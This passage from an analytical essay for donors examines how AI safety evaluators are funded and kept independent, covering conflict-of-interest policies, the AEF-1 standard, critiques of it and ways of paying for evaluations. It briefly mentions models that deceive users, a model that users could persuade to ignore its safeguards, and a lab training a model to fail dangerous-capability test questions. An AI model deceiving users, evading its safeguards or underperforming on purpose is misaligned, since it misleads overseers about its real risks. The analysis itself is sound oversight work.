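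| Staff with a stake in the lab | Asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust the report less | Recuses anyone with a financial interest | Discloses conflicts, under a separate policy | Recuses anyone with a job or significant financial interest there, including through a spouse or dependant |

METR's rule about money is the strictest of the four and stricter than its earlier policy, which allowed some gifts from lab employees. METR's *Why donate?* says that relying on a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy, and that independent money lets it pursue the research it finds most promising. The rule is easy to understand because, unlike the earlier one, it has no cap to calculate and doesn't distinguish between senior and junior staff. It is also expensive. Lab employees gave 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and METR would have had to turn that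 money away.

METR's free tokens are harder to classify. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) suggests asking who controls the resources that an evaluation runs on. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because nobody can withdraw it at will during the funded period. It counts a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. Among the 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that the paper assessed this way, groups that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing and models had at most partial independence.

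That result follows partly from the definitions, since the researchers count being able to keep testing without anyone's approval as part of independence. Their distinction is still useful for judging METR. If the labs stopped giving METR free tokens, it could still pay its salaries but would have to buy the model use or run fewer experiments. A donor should ask what the tokens would cost at list price and which projects would stop without them.

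Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay because it wants evaluation to become a functioning industry modelled on larger, established ones. It presents market-rate fees as the arrangement until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms. A market price offers some protection. If a lab paid $500,000 for work that a consultancy would do for $300,000, the extra $200,000 would in effect be a gift, so Apollo's ban on separate grants needs a limit on the fee to work. But few groups sell this service, so there may be no market price to compare with, and outsiders rarely see the fee.

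SecureBio's published principles give no reason for charging some companies and not others. SecureBio does commit to stating in every public report whether it received funding, which most evaluation reports leave unclear. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement next to the company's to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

Transluce permits the most kinds of payment and has the most detailed disclosure rules. Its stated aim is to show how its funding and relationships could affect its findings, or appear to. Its definition of an AI developer is worth borrowing because it includes organisations governed by substantially the same people as a developer, and it gives the OpenAI Foundation as an example. By that definition, SecureBio's $17.2 million grant was lab funding.

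Transluce's policy does not explicitly ban fees that depend on the result. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which rules them out, but he signed in a personal capacity. Adding one sentence to the policy would fix this.

### What AEF-1 requires

Three of these four groups also follow a common standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce founded and chairs the forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND among the other founding members, and says that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

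Conrad Stosz, the standard's lead author, is head of governance at Transluce, and his co-authors include staff of METR and SecureBio. So evaluators helped write the standard that a donor might use to judge them. That is normal for a professional standard, since few other people know the work well enough to write one, but it is a good reason to listen to outside critics.

The first of the standard's five parts covers access and resources. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator must at least be free to ask the model anything, and ideally should be able to see its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to follow up on its findings and enough time for a thorough assessment. SecureBio meets this part by asking for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, so it can measure what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards. It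 reports which versions it received and says if its access was too limited.

The second part covers conflicts of interest, and three of its requirements matter most to a donor:

- **Control (2.2).** The lab must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Policy (2.3).** The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- **Disclosure (2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist asks about particular cases, such as a competitor's equity stake in the evaluator, or staff who also work for the lab or its direct competitors.

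AEF-1 doesn't rule out lab fees, since SecureBio follows it and charges some labs. SecureBio says it meets this part of AEF-1 partly by refusing any funding that depends on results. Recusal depends a lot on each evaluator's own policy. Transluce wrote its rules to be consistent with requirement 2.3, and they apply to employees, board members and some contractors. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest, while Transluce's rules refer to a "significant" one, so Apollo's policy could cover smaller holdings.

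Under what the standard calls analytic autonomy, the evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results. SecureBio shows labs its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but the labs have no authority to remove results to hide poor performance. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. METR gave similar information in its November assessment of Anthropic.

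The evaluator fills in the AEF-1 checklist itself, separately for each evaluation. A completed checklist is therefore a set of specific public claims that somebody could later show to be false. That is better than a general promise of integrity, but it doesn't show that anyone independent has checked the safeguards.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in its September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators. It said that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the lab. It also said that, even if the evaluator's conclusions are unflattering, its funding should continue and labs should protect it from retaliation, including lawsuits. The letter doesn't define "significant" or say who would provide the money. It called AEF-1 one example of the terms needed and said that "far more work will be necessary".

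### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman's first post, in November 2026, was about the ties between the Forum's members and the AI industry. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He then read the standard and published a second post about its loopholes on 3 December, so a considered reply from the Forum is probably still to come.

His clearest point is that the checklist asks only whether staff *simultaneously* work for the lab or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the lab last month, has just finished a consulting job there or is waiting for an offer can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals' rules cover a longer period. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper, so someone who left a lab in January 2026 would have to declare that job until January 2030.

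He gives three examples:

- METR's November assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A METR employee who had left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The former job doesn't appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks, and whom OpenAI listed as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

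The first example is a bigger problem for the checklist than for METR. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR did tell its readers, but someone who looked only at the checklist would not have learned about them. Disclosing the talks also didn't take the person off the project.

METR's own policy has a better test, which Bak-Coleman quotes in his first post and uses to criticize the whole network of evaluators. Staff write down each potential conflict in full, along with what the person did on the project, and then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the assessment materially less. A job negotiation might pass the test if the person had only maintained the software, but probably not if they had drafted the conclusions.

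A second objection is that Requirement 2.2 bars the lab under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival lab from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement because of it. The practical risk looks small, since nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and Goodfire will mostly serve OpenAI's own researchers.

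The conflict would be larger if Goodfire published verdicts on OpenAI's models. Bak-Coleman points to two American heart associations that treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could do the same by letting someone with a conflict advise on the tests but not on the conclusions.

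He also thinks the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In his hypothetical, the evaluator gives his shares in the lab to his sister, and no specific question on the checklist would reveal it. He is right about the gap, but longer lists of relatives won't close it, because evaluators and lab employees often know each other socially. Any list would either miss important friendships or produce pages of trivial ones. METR's question about a reasonable outsider handles this better because it covers a sister, a former manager or a housemate without naming any of them.

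The same applies to donors. AEF-1 lets evaluators not disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. An evaluator couldn't investigate every person who gives $100, but it could ask anyone who supplies more than, say, a tenth of its budget whether they own a large stake in a lab, and publish the answer.

The gap Bak-Coleman sees over future access is the hardest to fix. AEF-1 covers a single evaluation, but the pressure comes from wanting access for the next one. Adan and colleagues raise a similar concern. They write that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator that already has enough access, and they ask whether that evaluator could keep working across several model releases and test aggressively without risking its access. An evaluator can't promise this by itself because it depends on the lab. The Forum has tried to address this by requesting protection from retaliation, but labs or governments would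 have to adopt that protection.

He is less fair when he contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with the one-page conflict-of-interest policy of an international committee of medical journal editors. Only one of AEF-1's five parts is about conflicts, and the others deal with matters such as access and methods that a journal's policy doesn't need to cover. His complaint that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI is stronger, since a look at medical practice would have turned up the rule about recent jobs.

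### What each safeguard can stop

Even if contingent fees are banned, the hope of another contract can influence an evaluator, so a donor should also ask how much of the money the lab committed to pay before the tests began. If a lab agrees to pay $100,000 for a first round of tests and may order a second round for $400,000 after reading the first report, it has committed to 20% of the possible total.

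Disclosing a payment lets readers adjust for it, but they still don't know how much to adjust. For example, two paid evaluators might each report that the model they tested deceives users in 2% of conversations, when one evaluator is unbiased and the other would have reported 3% if nobody had paid. A reader who knows about both fees and raises each figure by a quarter gets 2.5%, which is wrong for both models. Disclosure is more useful for deterring arrangements that a group would be embarrassed to describe, and it also lets researchers compare paid and unpaid reports later.

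Recusal can take a person with a stake off an evaluation, but the organisation may still have a stake of its own. Suppose an evaluator has 30 staff on equal salaries and gets 40% of its income from one lab. If an analyst who owns $20,000 of the lab's shares steps aside, the lab's fees still pay for about 12 of the 30 jobs, and the director who approves the report is responsible for all of them. Recusing the director wouldn't help much either, since a replacement would have the same budget to protect. To assess this conflict, a donor has to look at where the evaluator's income comes from.

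Refusing lab money removes the financial pressure, but METR's own account shows that an evaluator still needs labs to give it access. Control over the write-up stops a lab from deleting findings, but the evaluator can still choose to leave some out.

Private test questions also guard against a lab preparing its model for the test. SecureBio never shares some of its tasks with outsiders, and it regularly compares a model's results on those tasks with its results on the others. It also puts marker text, called canary strings, in its tests to help find tasks that have leaked. It doesn't give companies the solutions to its private tests, and it reports only summary scores so that developers can't work on particular questions.

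Cheating usually raises a model's score on the benchmark questions its lab has seen, but it can lower the score on tests for dangerous knowledge, where the lab may want a low result. Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of 100 private virology questions but only 40 of 100 that the lab has had for a year. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large. If earlier models scored equally well on both sets, a donor should suspect that the lab trained this one to fail or refuse the questions it knew about, and that the lower score understates the danger.

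### A checklist for donors

| Ask about | What would satisfy a sceptical donor | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one lab | The largest lab's share of income in each of the last three years, counting fees, grants and any foundation the lab's directors run | "Most of our funding is philanthropic" |
| Free model use | Its value at list price, what the group uses it for, and what would stop without it | A line thanking labs for credits |
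| Fees and findings | The contract clause, or a statement from both sides, showing how much the lab had committed to pay before testing | A general ban on contingent fees |
| Surviving a lost client | Enough savings or promised donations to keep the team for a year without its largest lab | Confidence that the lab will renew |
| Adverse findings about a paying client | A dated public report with a result that the client would have preferred to hide | Criticism of labs that have never paid |
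| Control of the write-up | Terms that limit redactions to named categories, and a note in each report on whether they affect the conclusions | A promise of "editorial independence" without the terms |
| Access and time | The dates, the model versions and any requests that the lab refused | "We tested the model before release" |
| Recent jobs and job talks | A declaration for each report, going back about four years and covering senior reviewers | A "no" to current employment |
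| Recusal | How many people stepped aside last year, and what they were not allowed to do | A policy that nobody has ever had to use |
| Private test questions | The size of the private set and the latest comparison with the shared one | "We keep some questions private" |
| Errata | A dated list of corrections, including some that made a client look worse | Years of reports and no corrections |
| Outside checks | A second team's rerun of some tests, or its reading of the transcripts without knowing who paid | Review by colleagues who depend on the same client |

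The rows about adverse findings, errata and outside checks deserve the most weight, because a group can't satisfy them by writing a better policy. Epoch AI's low score for OpenAI's o3 is a good example of an adverse finding, since OpenAI was a client, and SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 is another. SecureBio has also promised to publish errata when it finds mistakes or changes its mind, and a donor can ask to see them.

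No small nonprofit will meet every row, and some gaps have innocent explanations. A group that has published four reports may have had nothing to correct, and one with eight employees may have had nobody to recuse. If a contract forbids the evaluator from revealing a fee, disclosing it as a percentage of total income is usually enough. A donor should worry more about a group that refuses to answer a question it could easily answer, such as whether it keeps any private test questions.

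A donor's first question should also differ for each of the four groups. METR has no paying lab clients, so a donor should start by asking about its tokens and what it had to accept in return for access. Most of the system cards on Apollo's results page are OpenAI's, so a donor should first ask what share of Apollo's income comes from OpenAI. SecureBio should be able to say whether it treats the OpenAI Foundation's grant as lab money when it reports on OpenAI's models. Transluce has good rules for paid evaluations but, as of November, had not yet applied them, so a donor would learn more by asking again after its first paid evaluation.

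## Comparing other ways to pay for evaluations

Recusals, disclosures and private test questions limit how far a payer can sway an evaluator, but they don't change who the payer is. Labs, governments and charities could all pay for evaluations, and the table compares the main options.

| Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who sets the price | Who could punish a harsh report | How much money is available |
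|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab, by choice | The lab | The lab and the evaluator | The lab, by hiring someone else | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while labs want to spend it |
| The lab, because a law requires an audit | Usually the lab | The lab and the auditor | The lab, by hiring someone else next year | Whatever the audits cost |
| The lab, choosing from licensed verifiers | The lab, from a government's list | The lab and the verifier | The lab; the government could punish a soft report | Whatever the checks cost |
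| A fund that several labs fill | The fund | The fund | The labs, by leaving the fund | Perhaps $10 million to $50 million a year from each lab |
| A government | The government | The government | Politicians, through the budget | Potentially a lot, if voters and ministers agree |
| A charitable funder | The funder, from groups that apply | The evaluator proposes a budget and the funder accepts or cuts it | The funder, by not renewing | Enough for several small groups |

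Whoever pays, the lab still decides what the evaluator can see, unless a law takes that decision away from it.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, checking whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

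That is at least $200 million a year from each company. Anthropic's share over 18 days would match the AI Safety Fund's stated total of $10 million. Its annual share is only about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. But "capacity" is a loose word that could include Anthropic's own staff and computing as well as Accenture's fees.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though the company says the money should come from pooled or government sources that don't exist yet. Small versions of both do exist, since the AI Safety Fund pools lab money and the British government pays its own institute to test models, but neither is set up to keep a large outside team inside one lab for years. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem in the same announcement. It could have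 offered to put its $1 billion into a common pool if its rivals joined, which would have tested whether they wanted one.

Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to Stanciuc.

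Accenture's business of building projects on Claude creates a conflict of interest that would remain even if Anthropic never punished a harsh report. Suppose Accenture makes $60 million a year in profit from those projects and $6 million from evaluating Claude. If a harsh report led customers to cancel a tenth of the projects, Accenture would lose $6 million, as much as it makes from the evaluations. METR and Apollo Research don't sell Claude projects, so they wouldn't lose money this way.

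By DeAngelo's argument, Accenture's size should help, because a firm with many other clients has a lot to lose from a scandal. But a company that hires Accenture to install payroll software may not care much whether Accenture was too lenient in evaluating an AI model.

The SEC's rules for financial auditors are stricter about such ties. They generally forbid an audit firm from having a direct business relationship with an audit client, except to provide professional services or buy the client's products as an ordinary customer. Accenture's use of Claude Code might pass as an ordinary purchase, but a joint business group probably wouldn't.

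There is a reasonable case for hiring Accenture anyway. Anthropic says the firm understands how businesses use AI, which small evaluators may know less about, and few nonprofits could hire quickly enough to spend hundreds of millions of dollars well. Anthropic has also let METR, which it doesn't pay, into its offices. If both groups examined the same model separately, readers could compare a paid report with an unpaid one, and they would learn more about Accenture's independence than from any policy it might write.

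### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators the same day as the Accenture announcement. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, and Transluce has since counted more than 200 signatories. It's hard to see how Accenture could meet the letter's condition that an evaluator have no other significant business with the lab.

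The signatories don't name a preferred payer. They rule out labs owning or governing evaluators, but a lab could still pay directly if it committed several years of funding in advance, so that an unflattering report couldn't end it.

The prospect of a sale could create a conflict of interest even before a lab owns an assessor. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned it down, reportedly because it thought it would be more valuable on its own. The refusal is some evidence of independence. But a founder who hopes for such an offer has much more to gain from the lab's goodwill than an assessment fee, and the letter's rule against ownership would apply only after a sale.

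The signatories also want labs to embed several organisations and let them disagree publicly. This could do a lot to counter a lab's choice of lenient evaluators. Suppose the two most lenient groups available would raise an alarm about a borderline model 60% and 50% of the time. If a lab hires only one of them, the chance of an alarm is at most 60%. If it hires both and their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is 80% (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). Groups that use similar methods tend to miss the same problems, so the real chance would probably be lower.

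The signatories ask for the same access the lab gives its own highly privileged employees doing comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. They would allow only temporary redactions, in categories such as customer data, security and intellectual property. Some of the signatories run groups that would do the embedding, so they benefit from these terms, but a reader who wants reliable reports would want much the same terms.

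OpenAI's pilot falls well short on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

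Transluce refused a fee from OpenAI but still had to work within OpenAI's limits, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organizations intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, so Transluce has something to lose by annoying OpenAI, even though its donors cover the salaries.

### A fund that the labs fill

If labs supply the money, a common fund could at least take the choice of evaluator away from them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The plan cites spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company,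 so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which the plan compares with the audit fees of large American companies.

Four labs paying $30 million each would supply $120 million. If each evaluation cost $500,000, that would pay for 240, far more than outsiders do now. But a lab that rents most of its computing would pay little under this formula, because the cloud company builds the data centres and the lab has little capital spending of its own. A charge on total computing costs would be harder to avoid.

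Pooling labs' payments in a fund makes it harder for a lab to quietly punish an evaluator, even if the evaluator could lose just as much money. Suppose an evaluator earns $12 million a year, a quarter of it from each of four labs. If one lab drops it after a harsh report, it loses $3 million. Now suppose the four labs instead pay equally into a fund, which gives the evaluator the same $12 million as a tenth of its spending. If the same lab leaves the fund, the budget shrinks by a quarter and the evaluator may still lose $3 million. But a lab that pays directly can quietly hire another evaluator, while a lab that leaves the fund has to do so publicly, explain why, and reduce funding for the other nine-tenths of the fund's work.

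That protection depends on the fund being separate from the labs. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society, partly because competitors who pool money can run into antitrust law. They cite the AI Safety Fund under the Meridian Institute as a precedent. But Meridian had announced that it was closing the month before their article appeared, and the labs' own industry body has run the fund since, which shows how easily this separation can be lost.

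Several of their other proposals address pressures that would remain even if someone else paid. They would rotate the assessors who work with any one company, set up a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalise companies that retaliate. They say less about how the fund would choose among qualified assessors. Random assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment, would be the simplest way to stop a lab from lobbying for the assessor it prefers, though some tests need a specialist.

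Their case relies too heavily on financial auditing. They write that auditing research shows financial incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour, but studies of consulting fees have mixed results and mostly find small effects. The Gujarat evidence supports their design better, because a central pool there was part of a package that sharply reduced false reports.

A voluntary fund still needs labs to join. Each lab would prefer its rivals to pay for improving public trust in AI, and a lab with an alarming unreleased model has the most reason to stay out. The AI Safety Fund's four corporate founders don't appear to have added much money since 2023, which is a bad sign for a fund that would need several times more every year.

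### Licensed verifiers

Other proposals keep the lab as the payer but limit whom it can hire. A government would license private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations, to check whether labs meet safety goals that the government sets. Each lab would choose and pay one of these bodies. Some advocates would also give partial protection from lawsuits to labs that pass.

A verifier that needs a licence risks losing it, but the reward for passing could make labs keener to find a lenient verifier. If a lab thinks it has a 2% chance of facing a $1 billion claim, protection from that claim is worth about $20 million to it, far more than the $1 million that a verifier sure to pass its model might charge. Several verifiers competing for that business would be in much the same position as the rating agencies after issuers began to pay them.

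The government could withdraw licences from lenient verifiers, but it would struggle to identify them by their results. If a verifier checks three labs a year, a strict one that fails 20% of models would still pass all three about 51% of the time (0.8³), while a lenient one that fails 5% would pass all three 86% of the time. Three passes are therefore weak evidence of which kind it is. To tell them apart, the government would have to rerun some of the checks itself or pay another team to rerun them.

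### Audits that the law requires

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, a threshold Anthropic and OpenAI exceed many times over. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

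Illinois's SB 315 requires the developer to retain the auditor, which ordinarily means that the lab chooses and pays the auditor, as a public company does with its accountants. The law does require technical competence and screening for conflicts of interest. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

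Whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while still selling Claude projects may depend on how regulators and courts read "financial interest". In auditing, the phrase normally means an investment, such as shares or certain loans. It can hardly include the audit fee, because then no auditor could charge one. If it means only investments, Accenture could do both, provided neither company owned part of the other. If it covers any profitable relationship outside the audit, Accenture would have to choose between the two.

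The audit's scope is also narrow. The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what a developer's published safety framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the lab's internal use of its models. The auditor reports on whether the developer complies with the law's section on these frameworks and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). But the developer writes the framework. If a lab promises to stop a release only when a model can do nearly all the work of a bioweapons expert, an auditor could confirm that the lab kept its promise even if it released a model that fell just short of that threshold.

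The developer has 30 days to publish the audit report, but only as a "high-level summary". Donors who want to judge an auditor by its findings may have little to read.

The law also complicates matters for nonprofits that refuse lab money. If METR carried out one of these audits without charge, its donors would be paying a legal compliance cost for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A nonprofit could reasonably accept that in exchange for access it couldn't get otherwise, but donors should ask what other work the audit would displace.

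The European Union takes a softer approach in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which labs can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code sets out when a company must use independent assessors. Broadly, signatories with the riskiest models agree to appoint qualified outside evaluators in addition to doing their own testing. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is similar in safety to one already on the market that has been through the process, or if they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

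The Code creates no fund for evaluations, so a lab would normally pay the evaluator it appoints. The Code makes an exception for labs that can't find an evaluator, but donors can make it harder for a lab to claim that nobody was available by helping to build competent evaluation groups.

### Government money

A government, rather than the lab, can choose and pay the evaluator. It can also compel access, which no charity can do. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access from the developer, and fine it for refusing. On paper, this meets more of the signatories' conditions than anything the labs have offered. How well it works will depend on how often the Commission uses the power and whether it can hire people who understand the models.

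A government could pay for evaluations with fees on AI labs instead of taxes. Bak-Coleman says that embedded evaluation borrows from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work at the plant every day, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs them and decides where to send them. The commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, so a plant's owner helps to pay for its own inspection without choosing the inspector or negotiating the price. The same design would suit AI labs, which can afford the fees, and it would address a lab's power to hire and fire its evaluators better than a voluntary fund would.

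Governments can provide large sums when they choose to. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, more than ten times the size of the AI Safety Fund. The institute has also paid Apollo Research to develop tests, and the European AI Office has hired METR and Epoch AI. These contracts make independent evaluators less reliant on labs, though governments can also end them.

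Ministers have reasons to go easy on a lab. Britain's AI biosecurity laboratory depends on up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a government that wants to attract labs' offices and data centres may not welcome a report that embarrasses them. A change of government can also end a programme or redirect an evaluation body to the new ministers' priorities. An evaluator that got all its income from one government would have the same problem as one that relied on a single lab.

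### Philanthropists with stakes in labs

Charitable grants pay for much of the work of groups that refuse lab fees. Donors often treat this money as neutral, but Bak-Coleman disagrees because some billionaires who fund evaluators through charities also invest in AI companies.

Some of the investments he has in mind are public. When Anthropic announced its $124 million funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up Good Ventures, the main source of the money Coefficient Giving distributes. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-founded Schmidt Sciences. All three men have funded Epoch AI, directly or through these organisations. Epoch AI has evaluated models for Anthropic's rivals and done paid work for Anthropic.

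The 2021 announcement doesn't show what any of them owns today. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and links to a Forbes profile of Moskovitz and Tuna. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because he objects to the structure and how the public sees it, whatever the individuals intend.

Moving a stake into a charity is an improvement because it removes the owner's personal gain, but the charity's budget may still rise and fall with the lab's value. Suppose a funder has $15 billion, including $500 million in one lab's shares. If a damaging report cut the lab's value by 20%, the funder would lose $100 million, or about 0.7% of its wealth. The same fall at OpenAI would cut the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, by far its most important asset, by a fifth. Both have a conflict of interest, but the foundation's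 is much larger.

The difference in scale also weakens some of Bak-Coleman's comparisons. He cites a foundation funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris, and research showing that drug trials sponsored by manufacturers reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials. In both cases the money came from a company with a direct interest in the results. That resembles OpenAI paying for a test of its own model, or arguably the OpenAI Foundation's grants. A funder with a small minority holding has a less direct interest, and many large endowments hold shares in Google or Microsoft without anybody objecting to their grants.

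His argument about the whole field is stronger. He says the Forum's twelve member organisations share funders, staff and board members. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, formerly advised OpenAI and led the AI programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy. A grantmaker who doubts one of these evaluators may get little reassurance from a second opinion by another. The calculation that two lenient groups would raise an alarm 80% of the time assumed that they judge independently, so these overlaps are a reason to expect a lower rate.

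Shared backgrounds don't obviously make evaluators lenient, since funders who worry about AI may prefer stricter evaluations. Tallinn, for example, has invested in Anthropic but has also spent years funding work on extinction risk. Outsiders can test whether evaluators with Anthropic-linked funders go easier on Anthropic by checking whether those evaluators reach different verdicts on models that behave similarly. METR, a prominent evaluator, has published criticism of Anthropic's risk analysis.

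METR bans gifts from lab employees and Transluce discloses them, but neither policy fully covers a philanthropist who left the industry long ago and still owns lab shares. If evaluators asked their largest funders about such holdings, the most useful question would be whether lab shares make up more than, say, 5% of the funder's wealth. Funders would give up little privacy by answering, and readers could distinguish the $15 billion funder in the example from the OpenAI Foundation.

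A donor with no holdings in a lab can offer funding that is independent of the labs, which the largest funders may not be able to do. Suppose a group has revenue of $10 million, of which $3.8 million comes from lab employees. A $500,000 gift from such a donor would lower the lab-linked share only from 38% to about 36%. But if the donor committed to giving that amount every year for three years, the group could count on $1.5 million that neither a lab nor anyone who owns part of one could take away.

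## Weighing value against conflict for one organisation

A donor willing to commit money for several years still has to judge a particular group, usually one with a mixed record. Larkfield, an invented evaluator with invented figures, has an income of $6 million a year. Lab A pays $1.5 million and Lab B pays $600,000, so the two labs supply 35%. Donors with no stake in either lab give the rest.

That share is close to the 38% of revenue that Transluce got from lab employees in 2025, but those were gifts. Labs pay Larkfield fees, so a single decision at Lab A could end a quarter of Larkfield's income.

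Over three years Larkfield has tested ten models for the two labs and published eight of the reports, seven of them favourable. The other showed that users could persuade one of Lab B's models to ignore its safeguards, and Lab B hired Larkfield again the next year. By the odds calculation for a payment, that renewal is decent evidence that Lab B values the work. A donor considering a $500,000 gift has just read Larkfield's clean report on Lab A's newest model.

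### What the clean report is worth

Let d be the probability that Larkfield detects a real danger, and s the probability that it then softens or drops the finding. A dangerous model can get a clean report because Larkfield misses the danger, which has probability 1 − d, or because it detects the danger and softens or drops the finding, which has probability d × s. The total probability is 1 − d(1 − s).

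Suppose d is 0.8, and before reading the report the donor thought there was a 20% chance the model was dangerous. Assume also that Larkfield never raises a false alarm, so every safe model gets a clean report. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe.

| Chance that Larkfield softens a finding (s) | Dangerous models that get a clean report | All clean reports | Chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous |
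|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 840 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 880 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 920 | 13% |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

A clean report from a conflicted evaluator is still useful evidence, since even at s = 0.5 it lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 13%. But that is almost three times the chance that would remain if Larkfield reported everything it found. If Larkfield softened a quarter of its findings, a clean report would leave the donor with a 9% chance of danger, the same as a clean report from an evaluator with no conflict that caught only 60% of dangers.

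Nobody knows s for any real AI evaluator, and evidence from other fields is consistent with almost any row of the table. Studies of American auditors' consulting fees suggest that s is near zero. Gujarat's auditors, however, passed about two thirds of the readings that were actually over the limit. An evaluator that missed or hid two thirds of dangers would leave the donor's estimate at 14%.

Larkfield's criticism of Lab B should lower the donor's estimate of s, but only slightly. Suppose the donor thought 0, 0.25 and 0.5 equally likely, for an average of 0.25. An evaluator that softens half its findings would publish such a criticism half as often as one that softens none. After seeing one, the donor should give the three values probabilities of 44%, 33% and 22%, for an average of about 0.19. The chance of danger after the clean report is then 8% instead of 9%. Lab B is also the smaller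 client, so Larkfield risked a tenth of its income by criticising it and would risk a quarter by criticising Lab A.

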